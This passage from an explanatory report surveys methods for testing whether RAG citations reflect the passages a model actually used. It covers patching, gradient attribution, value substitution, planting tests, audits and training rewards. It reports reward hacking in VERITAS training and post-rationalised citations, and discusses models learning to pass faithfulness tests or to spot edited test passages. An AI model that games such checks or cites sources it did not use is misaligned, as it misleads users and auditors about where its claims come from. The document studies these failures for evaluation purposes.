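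A model that takes its answer from the passage also has to find the sentence about Uganda. *HeadMem* (2026) examined attention heads that retrieve information from long contexts and found that they match the question's words and miss evidence that uses none of those words. Answers also depend on these heads, since disabling 64 of them in a Llama model lowered its score on a retrieval test to 7.1, while disabling random sets of 64 left a median score of 48.2. Answering and citing could therefore both begin with the repeated name.

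The weak effect at the answer token also has a less worrying explanation. Patching can detect only differences between two runs. If Llama answers "Kampala" both times, once from the passage and once from memory, its activations at that token may be similar, and swapping them would change little. There must still be some effect, because the model predicts the bracket or period from the last answer token. Van Dort and Heuss do report a cluster of effects there.

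### Turning citations up and down

To test whether these components control citation, van Dort and Heuss multiplied the components' outputs by a constant. When Llama had failed to cite a relevant passage, multiplying by 1.2 produced the missing citation more than 90% of the time, with almost no effect on the answers. When Llama had cited an irrelevant passage, multiplying by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 spurious citations (69%) but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. With only 13 cases, the true removal rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 87%.

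When the same adjustment was applied to all the PopQA questions, turning the components up added correct citations but also a few spurious ones, and turning them down reduced both. The best setting was a modest 1.1. The components therefore affect how often the model cites, which is different from whether it cites what it used.

Van Dort and Heuss then tried the components, without further tuning, on 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several passages each. They counted a citation as correct only if the model cited all the required passages and no others. Multiplying by 1.2 raised that rate from 0.001 to 0.024, so the model still failed more than 97% of the time. Some failures were only in format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using a marker. The share of correct answers also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64, so the components probably do more than control citations.

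None of these measurements shows whether a citation is faithful. On HotpotQA, "correct" means that the model cited the passages annotators had marked as necessary, which a model answering from memory could also do. The patching experiments covered only one model, with one passage at a time. They therefore tested whether the model cites a passage, but not how it selects among several, as it must in ordinary RAG. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not map how the model produces the answer, so their claim that citing runs in parallel with answering is a hypothesis.

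### Tracing the answer back to passages

Other methods start with the answer and use the model's probabilities or gradients to find the passages that influenced it. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, MIRAGE, which has two steps.

MIRAGE first looks for answer tokens that depend on the context. For each token i, it computes the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the passages, keeping the question and the answer so far the same:

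mᵢ = D_KL( P(with passages) ‖ P(without passages) )

A token counts as context-sensitive if its score exceeds a threshold, such as the average for the answer plus one standard deviation.

MIRAGE then traces each such token to words in the passages. Suppose the model wrote "1931" but would have written "1929" without the passages. For each passage word j, MIRAGE computes

aⱼ = size of the gradient of [ p("1931") − p("1929") ] with respect to word j

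The gradient measures how much a tiny change in the model's representation of that word would shift its preference between the two years. MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring words, for example the top 5%, and cites the passages that contain them. An evaluator can compare these passages with the ones the model cited.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments of whether a passage supported an answer. MIRAGE agreed with the judgments 83.4% of the time without calibration and 86.7% with it, compared with 84.2% for a large entailment model that worked from translations. On ELI5, where an entailment model graded the citations, MIRAGE raised citation F1 from 30.6 to 45.6 for Zephyr. F1 rose only from 26.0 to 27.6 for Llama 2, because recall improved but precision fell.

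All these scores measure support, although MIRAGE is meant to measure influence. One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, and cited a passage that said the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. The entailment model accepted the citation, but MIRAGE linked the sentence to no passage. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the passage doesn't support the sentence. But the sentence looks like a misreading of the passage, in which case the passage did influence it and MIRAGE failed to detect that.

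MIRAGE can also miss a citation when the model has memorized the fact. If the model would have written "1931" without the passages, the two probabilities in the second formula are the same, and every gradient is zero. MIRAGE would then give the date no citation, even if the model had copied it from a passage.

ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Attributing Response to Context*, avoids gradients by removing one sentence of the context at a time. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two probability distributions with their average and ranges from 0 to 1 bit:

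JSD(c) = sum over answer tokens of JSD( P(token | full context) ‖ P(token | context without sentence c) )

The sentence with the highest score is the most likely source. When Qwen2-1.5B answered that a mosquito has two wings, ARC-JSD picked the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings", and the word "two" contributed most to the score. On questions with annotated evidence, ARC-JSD improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over earlier methods. Again, the annotations record which sentence supports the answer.

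One can make the same comparison inside the model by measuring how much each head's or MLP's output changes when the top sentence is missing. The most affected heads were mainly in the later layers. Disabling the top ten changed the answer distribution by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result had a spread of 0.76, so some random sets probably changed the distribution about as much as the top ten did.

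Li, Chen and colleagues suggest warning users that an answer is "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, because the model either answered from memory or had only irrelevant passages. But repeated evidence would also set off this warning. In the earlier bridge example, removing one of two passages with the date lowered the probability of "1931" from 0.98 to 0.96. If we treat all other continuations as one alternative, this is a change of only about 0.0025 bits. Removing both passages lowered the probability to 0.10, a change of about 0.69 bits. The system could therefore report that it had used no evidence when the answer depended heavily on the context.

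### Predictions with and without the passages

Removing the whole context at once avoids the problem of repeated evidence. Abbas and colleagues did this and measured the change at the disputed number, which they had altered to label each claim's origin. If the model learned a date in training, its confidence in that date should be high with or without the passages. Otherwise, its confidence should be low without them and high with them.

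This contrast gave the mean AUROC of 0.79 mentioned earlier, the best of the ten methods they compared. Measuring uncertainty as entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), they obtained these AUROCs:

| Measurement at the disputed number | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the passages are removed | 0.877 | 0.833 | 0.802 | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.697 |
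| Without passages only | 0.607 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.736 | 0.683 |
| With passages only | 0.191 | 0.480 | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.478 | 0.457 |

With the passages present, the scores were near chance for every model except the smallest, which had only six claims from memory. When a date is in the prompt, the model's confidence in it is high whether or not the date is also in the model's memory.

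In the first two rows, the change in entropy and the entropy without passages both average 0.77 for the five models other than the smallest. Adding the passages to the measurement therefore did not improve the average for these models. Yet entropy measured without passages can only show how well the model already knew the date, not whether it used the passages.

What a model knows predicts the labels because it rarely answers from memory when it doesn't know the answer. But the value substitution results showed that what a model knows is a poor guide to what it used. This explains why AUROC dropped to 0.651 among claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages. Among claims it could not produce, AUROC was 0.812, though only six claims in that group came from memory. Abbas and colleagues also conclude that their signal measures what the model knew, not what it used.

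The labels may even exaggerate the contrast, because they partly reflect resistance to an edit, and a model with a firm memory is more likely to resist.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled what models knew by fine-tuning three open models on one set of cybersecurity documents and holding back another. They built contexts with three segments from each set, then adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to identify which segments came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training also changed which segments the methods ranked highest, even though the questions and contexts were the same.

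This is good evidence that attribution scores depend on a model's prior knowledge in ways that are hard to interpret. But the labels record whether a segment came from the training documents, so they don't directly show whether the model used the segment in the prompt. A model trained on a segment could still use the copy in its prompt.

### Reading hidden states and attention

Abbas and colleagues tested only the model's output probabilities and acknowledge that they did not run methods that read attention or hidden states (the lists of numbers inside the model). Their results therefore do not support their broader suggestion that any detector reading the model's state with the context present measures the wrong quantity, because two runs can reach the same confident prediction through different internal steps.

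In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) offer evidence that hidden states carry more information. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, to tell whether a name came from the context or from memory. To build the training data, they asked each model for names from Wikipedia passages without showing it the passages. They then deleted the names the model knew from the passages, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to read them.

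The best probes reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the probes relied on more than the topic or wording. The probes also transferred to two other question sets, with 0.92 to 0.99 accuracy.

The labels are unusually clean because each example had only one available source. For the same reason, the probe may have learned to detect whether the name appears in the prompt, or whether the model can produce it without the passage. Neither cue shows which source the model used in the hard case, where the name is in the passage and the model could also have produced it without the passage. Nobody has independent labels to check the probe's output there.

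In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) looked at the citation marker instead of the claim. They examined two Llama models writing long reports from up to 15 documents. At the digit of each citation, they measured how closely the model's state matched the passages it attended to, how much attention went to the first token of the prompt, how strongly the MLPs changed the state, and whether attention and the MLPs pushed in the same direction.

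Classifiers built on these scores detected unsupported citations with an AUROC of at most 0.737. For the 8B model, only about a third of the citations the best classifier flagged were unsupported. Another language model supplied the labels by judging whether the cited document supported the text, so these classifiers, too, detect poor support.

Correct citations came with stronger MLP activity, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as the model's memory confirming what it read. But a model that recalled a claim and then cited a passage that agreed with it would also show strong MLP activity, and its citation would also be labeled correct, so the result is compatible with post-rationalization. MLP activity is also an imprecise measure of memory, because MLPs have other functions.

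### Comparing the answer's pathway with the citation's

A direct internal test would have to trace how the model produced the claim, trace how it chose the citation, and check whether the second process depends on the first. Van Dort and Heuss call for this comparison as future work, and no published study appears to have made it yet.

For the bridge example, a researcher could run the model on two versions of the context, one where passage 1 dates the bridge to 1931 and one where it gives 1948. Patching activations between the two runs would show which components carry the date from passage 1 to the answer. It would be sensible to start with the heads that specialize in retrieval. According to *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), they make up less than 5% of a model's heads, and disabling them does less harm when the model answers from its own knowledge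 than when it answers from the context.

To trace the citation, the researcher would measure the model's preference between citing passage 1 and passage 3, instead of between a bracket and a period. To connect the citation to the answer, the researcher would then take the original run and replace only the date information that the answer receives from passage 1 with the corresponding information from the 1948 run. If the model now writes "1948", that route can determine the answer. The researcher would also block the route and check whether the preference for citing passage 1 weakens.

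The three invented systems should give different results. The reader's answer and citation would both depend on the date information from passage 1. The recaller would keep its answer and citation, because it never took the date from the passage. The matcher's answer would depend on passage 1, but its citation would depend on the shared words.

Finding that the answer and the citation use some of the same heads would not be enough, because one head can perform different functions for different tokens. Ordinary patching identifies components but not the routes between them, so the researcher would need path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. Blocking a route has the same weakness as removing a passage, because the model may recover the date from memory or through other heads, and a route it normally uses would then look unimportant.

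The test would also need a control with random components. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) give an example in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They used patching in both directions and ablation (turning heads off) to find heads that affect how a small model weighs evidence in artificial prompts. Turning off eight of these heads lowered accuracy on a task in ordinary language by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of eight heads from the same layers. Van Dort and Heuss report no such control for their scaling experiments, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the components they chose.

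All of this requires access to the model's weights and activations. For a closed commercial model, only the developer and people it gives that access to could run the test.

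## Combining the tests into a judgement and acting on it

An auditor who can't see a model's weights can still control the passages it receives and read its answers. That is enough to run every test except those that examine the model's internals. How useful the results are depends on what the auditor wants to find out, so the auditor has to decide that before testing.

### Deciding what the audit has to show

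In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that the right test of an explanation depends on its use. Their main example is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, and both purposes affect what the stated reasons have to get right. Their argument is about explanations that pick out parts of a model's input, but it also applies to citations.

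A reader who will open the source to check a simple fact mostly needs the source to support it. A company that corrects its price list needs to know whether the answers will change too, which value substitution tests directly. A hospital that treats a citation as independent confirmation needs evidence of where the claim came from. A developer choosing between two ways of attaching citations should care most about planting.

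### The procedure in order

The auditor first makes sure that every run uses the same model version, saved passages and exact prompt. The number of worked examples in the prompt must also stay the same, because it can change how often a model answers from memory. Live search should be off, because a new search could return different pages. If possible, the model should always choose its most likely next token. Otherwise the auditor has to repeat each run to see how much the answers vary by chance.

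The simplest good way to sample is to draw questions at random from those real users asked and take one cited claim at random from each answer. Claims from the same answer share a context and tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 claims from 40 answers give less information than 200 claims from 200 answers. Khan and Bhuyan, who had up to seven claims per question, accounted for this by resampling whole questions 2,000 times and reporting the middle 95% of the results.

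The auditor should also count the questions excluded from the final rate. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 186 of 500 QAMPARI questions, and another 73 answers broke the citation format. The final rate covered only the remaining 241 questions.

The tests then run in this order:

1. Confirm that the cited passage was in the context and supports the claim. A citation that fails here is unfaithful and needs no further testing.
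2. If the claim contains a date or number, change it slightly in every passage, including the titles, and ask again. As a control, make a harmless edit to the same passages.
3. If the answer follows the false value, restore the other passages and change only the cited one.
4. If the claim has no value to change, remove the cited passage, then every passage that states the claim. As a control, remove an irrelevant passage.
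5. Plant words from the claim in an uncited passage. As a control, plant the same number of unrelated words.
6. If the weights are available, add an internal test, but don't let it overrule the others, since no published method has settled the hard cases.

The auditor should write down the main outcome before scoring anything, as Khan and Bhuyan did. With this many tests, it is easy to find one that makes a system look good or bad.

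| Result | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The cited passage doesn't support the claim | The citation is unfaithful |
| The answer keeps a value that is no longer in any passage | The claim probably came from memory, so the citation is probably unfaithful |
| The answer follows a false value in the cited passage alone | The cited passage probably supplied the value |
| The answer follows the false value only when every passage contains it | The context supplied the value, but the passage is uncertain |
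| The claim disappears when the cited passage is gone | The claim probably depended on that passage, if the control rarely has this effect |
| The claim survives every removal | Nothing about its origin |
| Citations move to the claim's words more often than to unrelated words | Wording affects which passages the system cites |

The last row describes the system, not any single citation.

### A worked audit of 200 claims

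The figures in this example are invented. A company's assistant answers staff questions using technical manuals. An auditor draws 200 questions from the logs and takes one cited claim from each answer. Eighteen citations fail the support check. Of the other 182 claims, 120 contain a number that the auditor can change and 62 do not.

| Test | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 200 | 18 fail |
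| False value in every passage | 120 | 92 follow it, 12 keep the original, 16 give no verdict |
| False value in the cited passage only | 92 | 66 follow it, 20 return to the original, 6 give no verdict |
| Cited passage removed | 62 | 27 claims disappear, 35 remain |
| Every passage with the claim removed | 35 | 19 claims disappear, 16 remain |
| Claim's words planted | 182 | 160 answers repeat the claim, and 24 of them cite the planted passage |

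The controls show some instability. A harmless edit removes the number from 7 of 120 answers, so some of the missing verdicts may be noise. Removing an irrelevant passage makes 3 of 62 claims disappear. Unrelated planted words receive 4 of 160 citations, compared with 24 for the claim's own words, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

Few of the claims that failed one test also failed the other. Of the 12 claims that kept their original value, 10 reappeared in the planting test, and 3 of those cited the planted passage. Of the 66 claims whose value followed the cited passage, 7 also cited the planted passage. Those 7 resemble the bridge example, where the matcher took its date from the right passage but chose citations by their wording.

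For a failure rate p among n claims, the Wilson interval, which Abbas and colleagues also used, is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 12 claims out of 104 with a clear verdict, the rate is 11.5% and the interval is 6.7% to 19.1%. It reflects only the luck of the sample. If all 16 claims without a verdict also came from memory, the rate would be 28 of 120, or 23%.

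Taken together, 30 citations failed (18 + 12), 93 have good evidence in their favor (66 + 27), and 77 remain undecided. Even if every verdict is right, the share of unfaithful citations could be anywhere from 15% to 54%. The auditor could report:

In a random sample of 200 cited claims, 18 citations (9%, 95% interval 5.8% to 13.8%) did not support their claims and are therefore unfaithful. For supported claims with a number we could change, we removed the original number from every passage. The assistant still gave that number in 12 of 104 clear cases (11.5%, interval 6.7% to 19.1%), so those claims probably came from memory. For 93 claims, we have good evidence that the cited passage supplied the content. We could not determine the origin of the other 77. The wording of a passage also affects whether the assistant cites it.

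It would be wrong to shorten this to "85% of citations are faithful", because that counts all 77 undecided claims as successes.

### Why the failure rates don't combine

The failure rates in this audit are 9% for support, 11.5% for value substitution and 15% for planting. Adding or averaging them wouldn't give an overall failure rate for the assistant, because they have different denominators (200, 104 and 160) and three claims failed two tests. Counting those three claims only once wouldn't fix this, because seven of the planting failures are among the 66 claims with the best evidence of a faithful citation.

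Averaging makes sense when several tests measure the same thing with some error. Shanklin and colleagues considered and rejected measurement error as the reason faithfulness tests disagree. They rewrote eight tests in a common form that specifies the inputs to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The tests differed in their definitions of what an explanation claims. One requires the model's score to fall when the words selected by an explanation are removed, while another requires the score to stay high when only those words remain. These two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and more careful measurement would not change that.

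Such disagreements are common. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to models' written explanations on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The measures disagreed on 48.3% of the items, averaged over four models.

Citation tests can give different results for the same model. On QAMPARI, Abbas and colleagues traced 2.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims to memory, while Khan and Bhuyan found that planted words attracted 9.1% of its citations. These rates measure different things, so they need not match, and the prompts and retrieval methods also differed.

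An average also hides what needs fixing. A system that fails value substitution 24% of the time and never follows planted words has the same average as one that never fails value substitution but follows planted words 24% of the time. The first needs to rely more on its passages, and the second needs a better way of choosing citations. Faizan and Alharthi keep their measures separate for this reason. Over 7,405 questions, their system scored 71.6% for citing the articles that annotators had marked as evidence but answered only 53.5% correctly.

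### When a warning is worth showing

Suppose a detector ranks claims by how likely they are to have come from memory, and the system puts a warning beside the highest-ranked ones. Without a warning, a reader may trust a citation that had nothing to do with the claim. A false warning makes the reader check a sound citation. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim cost c, and let P be the precision, the share of warnings that are correct. On average, each warning gains

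P · c − (1 − P) · 1 = P(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if the precision P exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 0.5 when the costs are equal, 0.25 at 3:1 and about 0.17 at 5:1.

Abbas and colleagues applied this rule to their detector, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passages. On ASQA, its highest precision was 0.45, with Qwen2.5-14B. Assuming a false warning does as much harm as a correct one does good, warnings therefore did more harm than good for all six models, however many claims received one. Under the same assumption, the only gain was on ELI5, from three correct warnings and one false one.

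Unequal penalties changed the result, mostly for one model. At a ratio of 3:1, warnings cut the total penalty by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but did not reduce it for the other three models. The largest reduction was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B at 5:1 with warnings on 35% of claims.

Both of the larger reductions fit the same set of warnings. Qwen2.5-14B had 280 scored claims, 56 of them from memory. Warning about 98 claims, 38 correctly and 60 wrongly, gives these totals:

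| Cost of a miss | No warnings | 98 warnings | Warnings on every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 78 | 224 |
| 3 | 168 | 114 | 224 |
| 5 | 280 | 150 | 224 |

At 5:1, even a warning on every claim would save 20%, so the detector doesn't deserve credit for the whole 46%.

These savings are probably overstated. Claims from memory made up 20% of the scored set, compared with 13.3% in the main results, because the scored set left out the 140 answers that followed the false value while objecting to it. If the detector wrongly flagged those at the same rate as other claims from the context, the savings would shrink to about 10% at 3:1 and 33% at 5:1. Abbas and colleagues also chose the best number of warnings after seeing the results, which a working system can't do.

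The paper concludes that the detector is not accurate enough to act on, which seems right for general use. In medicine, a miss might do 20 times as much harm as a false warning, and the required precision would be under 5%. But the same rule would justify warning about every claim in any system that answers from memory more than 5% of the time. It also assumes that readers take each warning equally seriously, when readers who see a warning on every sentence will soon ignore them all.

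### Does training for correct answers help?

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards to train models to search. In this method, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference and rewards a match. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training also improves citations. They compared three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with their shared base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each agent's citations followed planted words than the base model's did. A negative number is an improvement.

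| Dataset | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

None of the improvements was statistically detectable. The only clear difference was R-Search's 3.0-point increase on RAGTruth (interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but no difference was significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

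The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the rewards never depended on which passage the model cited. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 7 points. The base model's failure rate on Natural Questions was 14.0%, so training could have removed nearly half of these failures without the study reliably detecting it.

Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in retrieval couldn't affect the comparison. But the agents had learned to search repeatedly and might cite differently when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' rates cover different questions. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would also require a version trained on the same data without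 it, which the comparison didn't include.

Finally, the comparison used only planting, which tests how a model chooses its citations. Training could have changed how much the agents relied on their passages without affecting these rates.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

If rewards for correct answers don't improve citations, developers can reward the use of evidence directly. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, did this with VERITAS, a training method built on Search-R1. Its reward is

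R = R_answer + 0.05 · R_evidence + 0.02 · R_conclusion

R_answer is 1 for a correct answer. R_evidence is high if the model's written reasoning uses the text it has just retrieved, and R_conclusion is high if the final answer appears in that reasoning. A smaller model, trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments, scores the use of evidence.

The version without R_conclusion did best. Averaged over seven sets of questions, its evidence score rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and its accuracy from 0.431 to 0.447. These runs introduced the evidence reward only after the first pass through the training data. When the reward applied from the start, the evidence score reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 0.433. Xu, Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise the score without doing the task better. They used the same scoring model for training and evaluation,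 so the smaller gain to 0.697 could be partly reward hacking too. VERITAS scores written reasoning, not citations, and a model can discuss a passage at length after recalling the answer from memory.

SelfCite rewards the citations themselves. Chuang and colleagues built its training data by keeping each answer's statements and replacing its citations with the candidates that scored best for necessity and sufficiency. They then trained the model to prefer the revised answers to the originals. Across five tasks, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when they also selected among candidate citations after training.

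The best-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, so without a correction the model learned to cite more text. Average citation length grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues corrected for this by padding the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences, which brought F1 to 71.5. But with 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 dropped to 64.4.

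The SelfCite reward also gives little guidance when the model can produce a claim from memory, which is where post-rationalization happens. If a statement has a probability of 0.97 given only the cited text and 0.96 given the context without it, the reward is log(0.97 / 0.96), or about 0.01, and other citations would score much the same. Because the preferred and rejected versions contain the same statements, training teaches the model which passages to cite rather than where to get its claims.

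Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty during training. Software would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalize it if the citation moved to that passage. Nobody has yet reported trying this. The penalty should discourage the matcher's behavior but would do nothing about a recaller that looks for real support. If the planted words always appeared at the end of a passage, the model might learn to ignore the ends of passages.

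A better reward would make the model respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. *CARE-3D* (2026) comes close for questions about three-dimensional scenes. Its reward measures how much the evidence returned by a tool changes the probability of the correct answer. Its evaluation edits relevant evidence, which should change the answer, and irrelevant evidence, which should not. The same two edits would work well for testing text citations, because a model that ignored its context would fail the first and a model that changed its answer after every edit would fail the second.

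Much of the other work on training still measures only support. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct its own citations, and reports that the 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 by up to 18% in citation F1. That could help readers considerably, but it doesn't show that the citations are more faithful.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

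Another approach is to make the system choose its evidence before writing the answer. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a method by Slobodkin and colleagues that selects short spans from the sources, groups them by planned sentence, and writes each sentence from its group and the sentences already written. *EviGen* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, ranks evidence by how much it contributed to the prediction and restricts the language model to quoting and reasoning about that evidence.

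If the model that writes a sentence receives only the selected text, no other retrieved passage can have supplied the claim directly, although information from other passages can still reach the model through earlier sentences. The model could also write "1931" from memory even with passage 1 as its only evidence, so value substitution is still necessary. When software copies a quotation straight from the passage, however, the source of those words is certain.

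A weaker approach is to have one model list its evidence first while every passage remains in its context. CRAFT, a training method described in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), works this way. The model writes a plan, lists the passages it will use, reasons from them and then answers. Training rewards it for following the format, listing the right passages, answering correctly and producing reasoning that another model judges consistent with the evidence. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of reasoning judged faithful on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, rose from 58.5% to 83.9%, and the share of correct answers rose from 35.8% to 53.1%.

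Most of this gain didn't depend on the judge's reward, since training without it still reached 82.0%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues state that their score describes the written reasoning, not the model's underlying computation. They also acknowledge that using the same judge for training and evaluation is circular, although human annotators agreed with 93.0% of its decisions. The recaller could also score well by recalling the answer, listing the passages that contain it, and writing reasoning to match.

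### What a test is worth after training

Training a model to pass a test can make its citations more faithful, or it can teach the model to produce unfaithful citations that pass. The pass rate, p + (1 − p) · b in the earlier notation, doesn't show which has happened. Suppose that before training half the citations are faithful (p = 0.5) and 10% of the unfaithful ones pass (b = 0.1), for a pass rate of 55%. After training, the rate is 95%. If b is still 0.1, about 94% of the citations are now faithful. But if b has risen to 0.9, still only half are.

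A test that played no part in the training can help distinguish these cases. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses this design for written reasoning. It trains a model on one faithfulness measure and calculates the change on each of the others:

transfer = score on the other measure after training − score before training

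A developer could train a model's citations with removal rewards and evaluate them with value substitution and planting. If scores on those two tests improve little or not at all, that wouldn't prove the model had learned to exploit the reward, because a model can get better at choosing citations without relying more on its passages. But if the SelfCite reward rises while value substitution shows just as many claims from memory, the developer shouldn't say that the claims now come from the cited passages.

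Value substitution is harder to pass by a trick, since the model has to report a value it could only have got from the passage. But a model could learn to recognize edited passages and follow them while answering ordinary questions from memory. Qwen2.5-14B's objections show that some models already detect the edits. Training on false values also rewards the model for repeating false statements, so a system that passes perfectly may be easy to mislead with an inaccurate document.

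Auditors should therefore ask which tests the developer used in training or to select the released model, and give little weight to passes on those tests. Failures on them still count fully. If a model trained to ignore planted words at the end of a passage follows them when they appear in the middle, the training improved its performance on the test without fixing how it chooses citations.
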